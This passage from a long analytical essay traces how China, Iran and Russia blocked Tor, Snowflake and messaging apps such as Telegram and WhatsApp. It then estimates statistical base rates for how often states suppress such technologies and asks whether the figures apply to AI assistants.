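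In October 2016 the firewall began blocking new bridges before their release, including most of one batch about four weeks before the public could download the browser that contained it. To learn how the censors were finding the addresses, the researchers put one new bridge in the source code on a line marked as inactive. The firewall blocked an active bridge added at the same time but not this one. When the developers activated the line in December, the firewall blocked the bridge two days later. A program was most likely reading the file, since a person would probably have blocked both bridges at the start.

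All the bridges remained reachable from Iran throughout the tests, although Iran's censors had slowed Tor and other encrypted traffic in earlier years. In Kazakhstan the test computer could always open a connection, but on some bridges the connection stalled before Tor finished starting up. The method used in Iran would have missed this kind of blocking, so some bridges may not have worked there.

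#### What sets the delay

Built-in bridges in China stayed open for up to five weeks because an official looked for them only occasionally. The delay disappeared once a program took over the task. Technical difficulty cannot explain it, because the built-in bridges were easier to find than other targets that the same firewall handled faster. In 2011 it was finding private bridges within minutes. In 2014 it took three days to block the directory of VPN Gate, a new volunteer-run VPN service, and one more day to start collecting and blocking its servers automatically.

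Fifield and Tsai could only guess why most other censors ignored these bridges. The censors might have been careless, blocked Tor by recognizing its traffic instead of listing addresses, or considered Tor too small to matter.

Tools that censors find hard to identify can still escape blocking. During the 2016 tests, one obfs4 bridge that the Tor Project gave out individually, not built into the browser, stayed unblocked in China.

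### Hiding behind cloud companies, then behind volunteers

Another transport, meek, protects Tor with a technique called domain fronting. The readable part of a connection names a harmless site on a large cloud company's network, while the encrypted part directs the company's servers to pass the data on to Tor. A censor must therefore block the harmless site or the whole cloud service to stop meek. Li (2025) notes in *Advancing Obfuscation Strategies to Counter China's Great Firewall* that meek declined as China pressured the companies that run such networks.

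Domain fronting works only if the cloud company allows it. In April 2018 Google and Amazon stopped allowing it on their networks, and Microsoft later announced that it would do the same. The companies took away a workaround in every country at once, which no single censor could have done.

Tor now uses fronting through other companies, mainly for initial contact, but states can block that step too. Iran did so in parts of the country in January 2023, and noticeably fewer people used Snowflake, another Tor transport, according to the Tor Project. According to Tor developers' meeting notes from 2025, China had already blocked fronting through one content network, CDN77, and the developers were testing another (Tor Project).

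Snowflake relies on volunteers instead of the cloud company. A volunteer outside the censored country installs a browser extension that lets blocked users connect to Tor through the volunteer's computer. A central server called the broker matches each user with a volunteer, and the data travel over WebRTC, the technology that browsers use for video calls. *Snowflake, a censorship circumvention system using temporary WebRTC proxies* (Bocovich, Breault and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The volunteers' addresses change so often that a blocklist soon goes out of date. At the start of 2024, about 40,000 people were using Snowflake at any one time.

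#### How well Snowflake would resist a determined censor

Chen, Bocovich and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System*, tested this by behaving as a censor might. For 48 days in May and June 2025, two programs posed as users and recorded which volunteers the broker offered them. They collected more than 21,000 addresses from a pool of over 100,000 volunteers. At the end of that time the researchers calculated how much trouble a censor with this list could cause. If a share p of the volunteers offered to a user is not yet on the blocklist, the user can expect this many failures before a connection succeeds:

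expected failures = (1 − p) ÷ p

By late June the answer was about 25 to 27, so p had fallen below 4 percent. The researchers consider this disruptive but manageable. The censor would also have to keep collecting addresses, because a list that covered 79 percent of the next day's volunteers covered only about 65 percent of those seen two weeks later.

A censor that blocked whole networks, such as every customer of a German internet provider, would do far better. Blocking all the networks on the list would raise the expected number of failures to between 1,300 and 3,000. Blocking only the busiest 1 percent, about nine networks, would remove roughly 30 percent of the observed volunteers. That would affect none of the 100 most popular websites and about 2.5 percent of the top million, because most volunteers connect from home and home internet providers host few websites. The threat of collateral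 damage therefore protects Snowflake much less than it protected meek.

These calculations describe a possible attack. They assume that ordinary users get the same volunteers as the researchers' programs did. They also leave out the harm the attack would do to video calls and other direct connections between homes, which might deter a government. The researchers have since worked with Snowflake's developers on defences.

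### Iran and Russia

In March 2010 Iran was not blocking any Tor relays. In September 2011 Iran's filters began to recognize Tor by the short lifetime of its servers' security certificates. The Tor Project changed the certificates and released the fix the same day.

Iran's shutdowns have done more damage to Tor than its attempts to detect it. During the war with Israel in June 2025, demand for Snowflake rose so sharply that the number of volunteers visible to Chen and colleagues fell by 38 percent in three days. The researchers ended their measurements early to avoid adding to the load. Persian-language help requests to the Tor Project rose from 36 in May to 195 in June (Tor Project).

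*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that most circumvention tools were useless in the first days of the nationwide shutdown. Snowflake started working again later in January (Tor Project). When the internet came back, the government allowed only approved services, and traffic reached just a quarter of its earlier level. Under this kind of allowlist, a tool disguised as harmless traffic still fails unless it looks like traffic the state has approved. During the second shutdown, the Tor Project tried to help Iranians connect by hiding data in domain name system requests. The feedback was mostly negative, and Tor's other transports were not working either (Tor Project).

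Russia left Tor alone for much longer. By late 2021 it had more than 300,000 daily users, the second most of any country and about 15 percent of the world total. On 1 December some Russian internet providers began to block the relays, the built-in bridges, meek and Snowflake. *Russia started blocking Tor*, a report by the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), found signs of blocking on only 15 of the 65 networks with enough volunteer test data. Some customers on blocked networks could still connect. The providers recognized Snowflake by an unusual feature of how it opened connections, and the Tor Project prepared a fix within days. On 8 December the blocking paused for less than a day, according to the events listed with the Tor Project's *Bridge users by country and transport*.

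The Tor Project's next major countermeasure in Russia was WebTunnel, a transport that makes Tor look like an ordinary visit to a website. The project began distributing WebTunnel bridges in December 2024, and they worked well for about six months, until the censors started listing most of them in June 2025 (meskio and shelikhoo 2025, *Staying ahead of censors in 2025*). The developers then gave out new bridges through Telegram, where the censors found it harder to collect them all, but Russia blocked Telegram in April 2026.

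By the end of 2025 most Russian mobile operators were reportedly blocking obfs4 as well. When operators restricted customers to a list of approved sites, no Tor transport worked, according to the Tor Project's *User Support report for December 2025*. Lantern's research bibliography lists a new filter in Russia aimed at Snowflake, starting on 30 March 2026.

These responses were fast, but each state took years to first act against Tor. Tor's designers presented the network in 2004. If ordinary people began using it soon afterwards, China took about five years to act, Iran seven and Russia seventeen. These are upper limits, because nobody recorded when ordinary people in each country began using Tor. Shortwave and satellite television had only one or two years. Tor probably had longer because so few people used it.

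### How many people still use Tor

The Tor Project estimates its users by counting how often Tor programs request the list of relays. Its *Top-10 countries by bridge users*, as the website showed it in mid-2026, gives these daily averages for the three countries:

| Country | Daily users through bridges | Share of all bridge users |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 95,651 | 49% |
| Iran | 9,220 | 5% |
| China | 2,271 | 1% |

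None of the three is among the ten countries with the most direct users. Spain, in tenth place, had 147,017 (Tor Project's *Top-10 countries by relay users*), so Russia had fewer. That puts Russia's total between about 96,000 and 243,000, compared with more than 300,000 before the block. Russian use has therefore fallen by at least a fifth and perhaps by more than two thirds. It is unclear from the published figures whether it is below half of its peak, so Russia's suppression lag is still unknown after four and a half years of blocking.

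China's current number of bridge users is less than a quarter of the estimate for autumn 2009. If use did not recover for long in between, China had suppressed Tor by March 2010, about five months after the first large block and less than six years after the network's public debut. Iran's figure is harder to interpret because the 2026 shutdown may have lowered it.

All these estimates are rough. One study that used a different method put the worldwide total about four times higher than earlier estimates. Even with an error that large, Tor would have far fewer users in Russia than VPNs. More than a third of Russian adults use a VPN, over a hundred times the highest of these estimates for Tor in the country. Tor is slower because every message passes through three relays, and most people who want to watch a blocked video, unlike journalists and their sources, don't need anonymity.

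New workarounds have kept appearing in all of these countries, but they depend on a small number of people. Researchers working by hand often need weeks or months to find a way around a new kind of block, according to *CircumVolve, a study using large language models to search for censorship evasion* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. Volunteers also have to keep the relays running, and a denial-of-service attack was straining the relays in November 2026 (Kovacs, *Tor Updates DoS Defenses Again as Relay Attacks Continue*, 2026).

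## Encrypted messaging: blocking an app and supplying another

WhatsApp and Telegram each had more than 90 million monthly users in Russia in 2025, while Tor never had more than a few hundred thousand daily users there. The apps' users included soldiers, shopkeepers and government offices as well as critics of the Kremlin, so blocking such an app disrupts much more than political speech. Russia blocked Telegram in 2018 and gave up after two years. It tried again in 2026 while offering its own messenger, and by May more Russians were using the state's app than Telegram.

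### What end-to-end encryption hides

Most online services encrypt data between the user's phone and the company's servers, where the company can read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the phones of the people in the conversation can decrypt a message. WhatsApp, owned by the American company Meta, has protected all its chats this way since April 2016. Signal, run by an American non-profit, has always done so.

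The two phones need a shared key, and they have to agree on it over a network that others may be watching. The usual method relies on remainders. Suppose that everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Anna's phone picks a secret number, 7, raises 5 to that power, divides the result by 23 and sends Boris the remainder, 17. Boris's phone picks 3 and sends back 10. Each phone then raises the number it received to its own secret power, and both get the same remainder:

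10⁷ mod 23 = 17³ mod 23 = 14

An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 17 and 10, but not 14. With numbers this small, anyone could find the key by trying every possibility. Real apps use enormous numbers and a more complex version of the calculation, and they keep changing the key. The company passes along the public numbers but never learns the shared one, so it has no key to hand over if a government demands it.

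The company still knows which accounts exchange messages, when, and from which internet addresses. An internet provider can see that a phone is connecting to WhatsApp's servers, and police who get hold of an unlocked phone can read everything on it. End-to-end encryption also doesn't prevent blocking, because a censor only needs to recognize the app.

Telegram's ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted, although it is often called an encrypted messenger. Messages are encrypted on their way to Telegram's servers, but Telegram holds the keys, which lets users open their old messages on any device. Only "secret chats", which a user must start separately with one other person, are end-to-end encrypted. Group chats and channels never are.

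The Russian state dislikes Telegram in large part because of its channels, which let one publisher send posts to any number of subscribers. Mediascope (2024), Russia's main audience-measurement company, found in a study of late 2023 that most of the biggest channels covered news and politics. Middle-aged and older users spent almost half of their Telegram time reading channels and preferred WhatsApp for messages. Blocking Telegram therefore resembles jamming a radio station, while blocking WhatsApp mainly cuts off private conversations that the state can't read.

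### Why messengers are harder to block than Tor

A censor can block Tor's public relays with little disruption to other services, but a large messenger can run on servers rented from companies such as Amazon and Google, whose addresses also serve shops, banks and games. If a censor blocks one address, the messenger can switch to another and send the new one to its users' phones. The censor must then either keep blocking addresses one at a time or block whole ranges, including the other services that use them.

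A messaging app is also only useful if its user's friends, relatives and customers are on it. This protects a popular app because people don't want to leave alone, but once enough of them have moved to another app, the rest have a reason to follow.

### China: blocking before people depend on the app

China avoided most of these difficulties by acting while foreign messengers were still small there. The South Korean app KakaoTalk and the Japanese app LINE stopped working in July 2014, and Telegram a year later. In July 2017 WhatsApp users in China could no longer send photos or voice messages. By late September text messages were failing too, about three weeks before a Communist Party congress.

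By then almost everyone in China with a smartphone used WeChat, which the Chinese company Tencent had launched in 2011. It had about 960 million monthly active accounts in mid-2017, and people also used it to pay in shops and book taxis. Losing WhatsApp therefore mostly affected people with contacts abroad. WeChat has no end-to-end encryption, and Tencent removes messages that the government forbids.

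Signal had about half a million iPhone downloads in China when it stopped working there on 16 March 2021, while WeChat had more than 1.2 billion accounts. In April 2024 Apple removed WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram from its Chinese app store on the government's orders, which made them harder to install even for people with a VPN.

WhatsApp appeared in 2009, so the first-measure lag in China was at most eight years. Neither WhatsApp nor Signal ever had a mass audience there, so a suppression lag, which depends on the audience falling by half, would mean little.

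### Iran: blocking an app that half the country used

By early 2018 Telegram had about 40 million users in Iran, roughly half the population. Users read news in its channels, and many small businesses sold through them. The government blocked Telegram for about two weeks during that winter's protests. On 30 April 2018 a court ordered a permanent block.

The state told people to use domestic messengers such as Soroush. But their friends weren't using these apps, and many people assumed that the security services had access to them. Some kept using Telegram through modified versions of the app that worked without a VPN. The authorities tolerated these versions for months, and many Iranians suspected that they were a trap. Others turned to VPNs, and many conversations moved to WhatsApp, which Iran blocked during the protests of September 2022 and unblocked in December 2024.

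Iran blocked Telegram within five years of its launch in 2013, but millions of people kept using it for years afterward. Durov has said that what he calls the Digital Resistance has 50 million members in Iran, according to Meduza's *Telegram founder says 65 million Russians use app daily via VPN* (2026). He has an interest in a high number, and his count isn't comparable with the estimate of 40 million users in 2018, so it is unclear whether Telegram lost half its Iranian audience.

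### Russia's first attempt, 2018 to 2020

Russia's 2016 Yarovaya law requires online services to give their decryption keys to the Federal Security Service (FSB) on request. Telegram said it could not comply, which was true of its secret chats but not of its ordinary ones. A court ordered the app blocked on 13 April 2018, and the regulator Roskomnadzor began blocking it three days later. *Why Did Messaging App Telegram Fall From Grace in Russia?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) dates the first attempt to block Telegram to 2017, when the dispute over the keys was already under way.

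Telegram moved its traffic to addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, and Roskomnadzor blocked those too. Within about a week, Roskomnadzor's blocklist had more than 15 million addresses. Online shops went down, some calls on the messaging app Viber failed, and the Kremlin museums had trouble selling tickets online, but Telegram kept working for most of its users.

Kolomychenko gives two reasons why the block failed. Not every operator or region had deep packet inspection equipment, so Roskomnadzor had to block IP addresses, which Telegram could easily change. Roskomnadzor then had to stop blocking millions of these addresses to avoid paralyzing the Russian internet. It lifted the block on 18 June 2020, citing Durov's willingness to help fight terrorism. That month, Durov said that Telegram had at least 30 million users in Russia and that the block had not slowed its growth.

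The Kremlin and nearly every state agency then opened channels on Telegram. Its audience also grew because the state was blocking competing apps. After Russia blocked Instagram in March 2022, Telegram's average daily reach rose from 23 to 33 percent, according to Re: Russia.

### Russia's second attempt, 2025 to 2026

By the time Russia acted against Telegram again, Russian network operators had installed the filtering devices that the 2019 law required, so Roskomnadzor could slow down Telegram without blocking Amazon.

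In August 2025 Russia stopped voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and by late December WhatsApp was running about 80 percent slower, Karymova reports. Telegram began slowing down in February 2026. On 12 February the Kremlin confirmed that it had blocked WhatsApp and suggested that people use the state-backed messenger Max instead, according to *Kremlin confirms that Russia has blocked WhatsApp* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The Berkman Klein Center's *Russia blocked Telegram* (2026) summarizes volunteer tests by the measurement group OONI, which found a rising number of failed connections to Telegram from about 15 March. In the first ten days of April, Telegram's availability without a VPN fell to 5 percent, according to *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW.

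Gradual restriction has an advantage over a sudden block. When China blocked Instagram overnight in 2014, many users installed VPNs within days. If an app first loses its calls and then loads photos slowly, people have less reason to install a VPN on any particular day and more time to switch to another messenger. Russians still installed VPNs in large numbers despite the gradual restrictions, though. Monthly use of Telegram fell by only 1.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, when the app still worked part of the time.

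#### The state's own messenger

The Russian technology company VK launched Max in the spring of 2025. Dawn's *Russia blocks WhatsApp and Telegram* (2026) notes that a subsidiary of the state-owned gas company Gazprom controls VK, and that Max lacks end-to-end encryption. Many Russians had reason to distrust it. VK also owns the social network VKontakte, which, according to Kolomychenko, has repeatedly given user data to investigators who sent only an email. She cites rights groups' estimate that VKontakte posts figure in 15 percent of criminal cases against Russians who oppose the war.

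The government made Max hard to avoid. Manufacturers must install it on every new phone and tablet sold in Russia, and organizations have had to sign up. Some people told Human Rights Watch that they couldn't open Gosuslugi, the state services portal, without it. Max is also on the list of services that stay available when the authorities restrict mobile internet, and at those times a VPN can't restore access to Telegram.

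From 1 August 2026 Russia's four big mobile operators stopped charging for data used in Max, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026). The head of Beeline, one of the four, called Max "part of the state's digital infrastructure". By contrast, the proposed charges for foreign traffic would make it more expensive to use Telegram over a VPN.

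OSW judged in April that Max had failed to become popular. More than 107 million people had registered, but many limited their use because they feared surveillance. But by June, Mediascope counted 69 million people using it on an average day, almost twice as many as Telegram, according to Proskura (2026). Some of these users keep Max on a separate phone, so high use doesn't show that people trust it. In March, experts said the app sent requests to WhatsApp and Telegram addresses and might be checking whether a VPN was running, which Max denied.

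Foreign companies can also restrict a state's substitute app. Apple removed Max from its app store in June 2026, and Google removed it, along with VK's other apps, in mid-July. The European Union also sanctioned VK that month for developing Max. The removals left Max on phones that already had it, and Android owners could still install it without Google's store.

#### Following people to other apps

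Some Russians turned to apps other than Max and Telegram. In March 2026 the Turkish app BiP had 1.68 million users in Russia, China's WeChat about 1.15 million and KakaoTalk 436,000, according to the mobile operator MTS. Their combined total was 60 percent higher than a month earlier. Meduza (2026), also using MTS data, reports that in the second quarter KakaoTalk had nearly 1.3 million users and the American app imo had 12.2 million. Even combined, these apps had far fewer users than Max and Telegram.

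In July KakaoTalk and BiP began to fail. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, quoted by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, blamed Russian regulators, who gave no explanation. The center is a government body of a country at war with Russia, so it isn't a neutral source, but its explanation fits what happened to the larger apps. Neither app comes from a country that Russia treats as its main enemy. Such apps can help people get around blocks only while they have few users, because regulators notice them as they grow.

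Telega, an unofficial version of Telegram, grew fastest of all, to nearly 7.5 million monthly users, according to Meduza (2026). Apple removed it from the App Store in early April after its security certificates were revoked. Telega met the same demand as modified versions of Telegram had in Iran eight years earlier, and users took the same risk that the app's maker might be able to read their messages.

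In July the state also put Durov on its list of terrorists and extremists, as RFE/RL's *Russia Designates Telegram Founder Pavel Durov As A 'Terrorist'* reports, and the FSB charged him in his absence with assisting terrorist activity. He lives abroad, so the charge is unlikely to change how Telegram runs, but it may worry people in Russia who pay Telegram for subscriptions or advertising. Kommersant (2026), which reported the charge, counted 16 countries that have restricted Telegram at some time.

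### Did the audience halve or grow?

Published figures for 2026 differ on whether Telegram's audience grew or shrank. In June, Antipov (2026) reported on a Russian security news site that WhatsApp and Telegram had each lost nearly half their audience since January. In October, the Russian trade site Sostav.ru (2026) reported that, according to the Moscow consultancy Digital Budget, WhatsApp had lost 30 percent of its audience in a year and Telegram had gained 26 percent.

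| What the figure counts | WhatsApp | Telegram |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users on Android phones (Digital Budget), September 2025 to September 2026 | 82m to 57.9m | 91m to 114m |
| Monthly users on phones and computers (Mediascope), January to June 2026 | 89.4m to 63.5m | 96.0m to 75.7m |
| Users on an average day, January to May 2026 | about 45m to 25.6m | about 79m to 40.2m |

The January figures in the last row are calculated from the May figures and the reported falls of 43 and 49.3 percent. These daily figures came from the advertising group Rodnaya Rech. Mediascope's daily figures for June (23.6 million for WhatsApp and 35.4 million for Telegram) continue the trend without a jump, so the two sources probably share the same data.

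Much of the disagreement comes from counting by the month or by the day. CNews (2026) explains that Digital Budget counts anyone who opens the Android app and does something in it at least once in a month. Someone who used to open Telegram every day and now bothers only once a week, when the VPN works, still counts as one monthly user. In the daily figure that person shrinks to a seventh of a user. The two measures are related as follows:

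average daily users = monthly users × share of days on which a user opens the app

In January, the share of Telegram's monthly users who opened it on an average day was 79 ÷ 96, or about 0.82, so the average user opened it on 25 days out of 30. In June the share was 35.4 ÷ 75.7, or about 0.47, which is 14 days. Telegram lost about a fifth of its monthly users over those months, and those who stayed used it much less often. WhatsApp's share fell from about 0.50 to 0.37. After 1980, most listeners to jammed shortwave stations also kept tuning in, but less often.

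This explains how a service can keep most of its monthly users while its daily audience halves, but not how Digital Budget could count 114 million monthly Telegram users in September when Mediascope had counted 75.7 million in June. Digital Budget's figure should be lower, because it leaves out iPhones and computers. Its WhatsApp figure is lower, at 82 million at the start of the period. Tengrinews' *Ban didn't work* reports that Mediascope counted more than 97 million WhatsApp users in August 2025. For Telegram both companies counted 91 million, so Digital Budget may not have counted the two apps in the same way.

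Digital Budget's number also looks too high. OSW's *The Great Russian Firewall* puts the number of Russians online at about 136 million at the end of 2025. If Digital Budget were counting people, 84 percent of Russians online would be using Telegram on Android phones alone, and many Russians have iPhones. It may be counting phones, in which case a person who bought a second phone to keep Max away from private messages would count twice. Telegram could also have regained users over the summer, but it is unlikely to have grown by half in three months. Mediascope's figures for Telegram are more believable. Both companies' figures show that WhatsApp lost about three in ten of its monthly users, although over different periods.

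Durov wrote on 4 April that 65 million Russians were using Telegram every day through VPNs. Mediascope's daily figure for May was 40.2 million, and some of the gap may be a real fall in use over those weeks. Durov has the server records, but VPNs hide where users are, so even Telegram has to infer who is in Russia.

The announced totals for Max need the same care. Antipov quotes a daily audience of 87 million in June, while Mediascope reported 69 million. In October Monakhova (2026) reported more than 90 million daily users and 140 million installations. The October announcement also mentioned 11.5 million users in other countries, whom Mediascope excludes because it counts only people in Russia aged 12 or over.

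Whether Russia has suppressed these apps therefore depends on the measure. By monthly users, neither had fallen below half of its peak by June. By daily users, Telegram fell to about 45 percent of its January level in June, four months after the slowdown began. If it stays there, Russia will have suppressed Telegram by that measure on its second attempt, nearly thirteen years after the app's launch. But use may recover. By Digital Budget's count, WhatsApp's audience grew by 1.7 percent in July and 4.4 percent in August, its first growth in a year, then slipped by 0.5 percent in September. Experts attributed the growth to people learning new ways to connect, and perhaps to the removal of Max from the app stores.

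People also still publish on Telegram. Sergeeva (2026) reports that Max and Telegram together carried 692 million of the 1.42 billion posts on Russian social media in September 2026.

### Why the second block worked better than the first

The plainest difference between 2018 and 2026 is that Roskomnadzor had better equipment. In 2018 it blocked millions of addresses, but most people could still use Telegram. In 2026 it blocked far fewer unrelated sites, and Telegram hardly worked without a VPN. The better equipment didn't end collateral damage, though. In early April 2026, bank payments failed across much of the country and people had to use cash. Durov blamed the campaign against VPNs, and industry sources told Bloomberg that the crackdown may have caused the failures (TechSpot, 2026), but nobody has published proof.

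The government also accepted damage that would probably have stopped it in 2018. According to OSW, 85 percent of companies surveyed by Russia's main business lobby called the effects of the internet restrictions "critical" or "significant". Soldiers at the front lost Telegram, which they had used to pass on coordinates and hold meetings. Putin's approval rating fell, but the block stayed. In 2018 the government had far less to fear from Telegram, which was smaller, and Russia was not fighting a full-scale war.

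Max gave people an alternative, but its effect is hard to separate from the block's. In June Max had 86.2 million monthly users and Telegram 75.7 million. Together that is about 26 million more than the number of Russians online, so at least that many must have used both. Some would have joined Max even without the block because a school, an employer or the state portal required it.

A domestic messaging service seems to help a state most when people need it for something else, as Chinese users need WeChat to pay and Russians increasingly need Max to deal with officials. Iran had filters, domestic messengers and a willingness to disrupt its own economy, but few people wanted the messengers and the government did not manage to make them unavoidable. In Russia, VKontakte was already among the most used sites in 2018, but it didn't draw people away from Telegram either. Three countries can't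 prove this, because they also differ in their wealth, their involvement in wars and how early they acted.

The block reduced the state's own audience. In the second half of March, pro-government channels on Telegram lost about 40 percent of their views, while opposition channels lost 17 percent, according to figures from the newspaper Novaya Gazeta cited by OSW. Opposition readers were more likely to have a VPN already. But pro-government channels can rebuild their audience on Max, while opposition editors who moved there would be writing on a network that the state can read.

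## What base rate the five histories give

Nobody can yet tell whether Russia's second block of Telegram will last. One way to guess is to study Russia's filters, laws and state messenger in detail. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) calls this the inside view, and argues that it makes people overconfident because they treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The outside view starts instead from a base rate, in this case how often and how fast states have suppressed comparable technologies.

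### Thirteen contests between a state and a technology

Each row of the table pairs one country with one technology. The lags in brackets are differences between calendar years, so they may be off by up to a year. For Tor and the messengers, "arrival" is the year of launch, so those lags are upper limits. A technology counts as suppressed once its use falls to half its peak. Observation stops in 1988 for the Soviet Union, the year jamming ended, and in 2026 for the other unfinished cases.

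| Case | Arrival | First measure | Suppressed? | Use that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, shortwave | 1947 | 1948 (1) | No, in 41 years | About a quarter of adults weekly |
| China, satellite TV | 1991 | 1993 (2) | Yes, about 1996 (5) | Illegal dishes, some foreign shows on cable |
| Saudi Arabia, satellite TV | 1991 | 1994 (3) | Peak unknown | Audience grew |
| Iran, satellite TV | 1993 | 1994 (1) | No, in 33 years | Dishes in about 70% of households |
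| China, Tor | 2004 | 2009 (5) | Yes, 2010 (6) | About 2,300 bridge users a day |
| Iran, Tor | 2004 | 2011 (7) | Unclear after 22 years | About 9,200 bridge users a day |
| Russia, Tor | 2004 | 2021 (17) | Unclear after 22 years | 96,000 to 243,000 users a day |
| China, WhatsApp | 2009 | 2017 (8) | Never had a mass audience | Very little |
| Russia, WhatsApp | 2009 | 2025 (16) | No, in 17 years | 71% of January's monthly users |
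| Iran, Telegram | 2013 | 2018 (5) | Unclear after 13 years | 50 million users, by its founder's count |
| Russia, Telegram | 2013 | 2018 (5) | Not by monthly users, in 13 years | 79% of January's monthly users, 45% of daily |
| Iran, VPNs | 2018 | No clear date | No, in 8 years | Common until the 2026 shutdowns, unclear since |
| Russia, VPNs | 2022 | 2017 law (0) | No, in 4 years | More than a third of adults |

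The treatment of VPNs involves two judgements. Russia's law against VPNs came before most Russians had any reason to use one, so its lag is counted as zero. Measured from 2012, when systematic online censorship began, the lag would be five years. VPNs in China are left out because there is no good date for their arrival.

### Time to the first countermeasure

Twelve cases have a date for the first serious countermeasure. From shortest to longest, the lags are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 7, 8, 16 and 17 years, with a median of 5 years.

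That is slower than the history of jamming suggests. The four lags for radio and television run from 1 to 3 years, while the eight for internet tools have a median of 6. Part of the gap arises because the lags are counted from launch, but more of it comes from governments' lack of interest. Russia left Tor alone for 17 years and WhatsApp for 16. Kerr (2014), in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, argues that non-democratic governments weigh the reputation and business they would lose by restricting the internet against the unrest they fear if they don't. Once such a government wanted to act, it could do so quickly. Russia had stood out among these governments for leaving the internet relatively open, but within two weeks of taking effect in November 2012, its blacklist law had led to bans on more than 180 sites.

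The 5-year median also leaves out governments that never acted, because every one of the twelve cases involves a state that took a countermeasure. If each case were paired with another country where the same technology arrived but the government did nothing for more than 17 years, the median would rise to 17 years. Only half of the 24 cases would then have a first countermeasure, the last of them after 17 years.

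### Averaging cases that have not ended

Only two cases ended in clear suppression, both in China, after 5 and 6 years. Averaging those two gives 5.5 years, which is badly misleading, because it ignores nine other cases in which the technology lasted from 4 to 41 years without clearly losing half its users. (Saudi television and Chinese WhatsApp drop out, since neither has a peak to measure against.)

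The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method in medical statistics, counts an unfinished case for as long as it was observed. Each time a case ends, one calculates the share of cases at risk that did not end then. The cases at risk are those that had lasted that long and were still under observation. Multiplying these shares together gives the share that survived to date.

Russian VPNs leave the count after 4 years, because that is as long as anyone has observed them. That leaves ten cases at risk when Chinese satellite television ends at year 5, and nine when Chinese Tor ends at year 6:

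share not suppressed = (1 − 1/10) × (1 − 1/9) = 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.80

By this estimate, states suppress about 10 percent of technologies by the fifth year and 20 percent by the sixth. The records show no later suppressions, so the share not suppressed stays at 80 percent. Because that share never falls to half, the median time to suppression is longer than these records can show. After 22 years, the estimate depends on only two cases, Soviet radio and Iranian satellite dishes.

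A simpler method is to assume a constant yearly risk and divide the number of endings by the total years observed. If 4 cases ended in 90 case-years, the rate would be 4 ÷ 90, or 0.044 a year. The chance of surviving five years would be (1 − 0.044)⁵, or about 0.80, so about 20 percent would end within five years.

The eleven usable cases add up to 184 case-years with 2 endings, a rate of 0.011 a year. At that rate, the chance of suppression within five years is 1 − (1 − 0.011)⁵, or about 5 percent.

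With only two endings, luck could easily have made the count one or four. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0013 to 0.039 a year. At the lower rate, two or more endings would occur only one time in forty, and at the higher rate, two or fewer would be equally unlikely. These limits widen the 5 percent estimate to a range of about 1 to 18 percent.

The five-year estimates, 10 percent from Kaplan-Meier and 5 percent from the constant rate, differ because both suppressions came early. States may suppress a technology in its first few years or not at all, but two cases are too few to establish that.

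The rate also depends on when counting starts. Years in which Russia ignored Tor count as years in which Tor survived, although Russia wasn't trying to block it. Counting from a state's first measure against each technology instead, and leaving out Iranian VPNs for lack of a date, gives 2 endings in 117 case-years, or about 8 percent within five years.

### Moving the threshold

A stricter test requires use to fall below a tenth of its peak. Tor in China does not meet it on the available figures, since about 2,300 users remain of an estimated total of just over 10,000. Satellite television in China meets it only on a generous reading of the evidence that foreign channels' reach was close to zero.

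Under a looser test, a technology counts as suppressed if its use falls below three quarters of its peak. WhatsApp in Russia meets this test, as does Telegram when measured by daily users, and Tor in Russia probably does too. All three results are provisional because they rest on 2026 usage levels that may not last.

| Use falls below | Endings | Case-years | Within 5 years, constant rate | Within 5 years, Kaplan-Meier | Within 20 years, constant rate | Within 20 years, Kaplan-Meier |
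|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of peak | 1 | 200 | 2.5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Half of peak | 2 | 184 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Three quarters of peak | 5 | 184 | 13% | 10% | 42% | 45% |

The loose test doesn't change the five-year Kaplan-Meier figure, because the additional endings it counts came 13, 17 and 22 years after arrival. The threshold matters much more over the long run. The share of surviving technologies falls below half only under the loosest test, at 22 years, so only that test gives a median suppression lag.

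How doubtful cases are classified matters about as much as the threshold. If the threshold stayed at half but Tor and Telegram counted as suppressed in both Iran and Russia, there would be 6 endings and a base rate of about 15 percent within five years.

### What the forecast assumes

Anyone who applies these figures to AI assistants is making an argument with three premises:

1. The cases in the table are representative of what happens when a state restricts a liberation technology.
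2. Losing half its users is a reasonable test of whether the state has neutralized the technology.
3. AI assistants belong to the same class of technologies.

If all three premises hold, a newly arrived assistant that a state tries to restrict has roughly a one in twenty chance of losing half its users for good within five years. Whether assistants belong to the class depends on how they work and on what states have done about them so far. The other two premises can be tested against evidence from the older technologies.

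#### Are the cases representative?

Historians and journalists write about long, visible struggles. Forty years of Soviet jamming left archives, memoirs and audience surveys, but a government that blocks an app before many people have heard of it leaves almost no record of its success. China blocked five foreign messengers this way between 2014 and 2021 and plainly got what it wanted.

Counting those five apps as suppressed, each observed from the year of its launch to the year of its block, gives 7 suppressions in 208 case-years. This triples the chance of suppression within five years, from 5 to 16 percent. A forecast of whether a government will get its way should probably include them, but a forecast of whether a technology that millions already use will survive should not.

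The cases are also not independent, although the range of 1 to 18 percent assumed they were. The thirteen rows come from five states, and both endings come from China. The agencies, budget and filtering system China used against satellite dishes only partly overlapped with those it used against Tor, but the same party ruled throughout and pursued the same aim. The other states had no endings in 173 case-years. If their true rate were 0.017 a year, a run that long without an ending would happen only about one time in twenty, so the risk outside China is probably below 8 percent in five years. Of the four states with a usable record (China, Iran, Russia and the Soviet Union), only China has clearly suppressed any of these technologies. One in four is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1 percent to about 80 percent.

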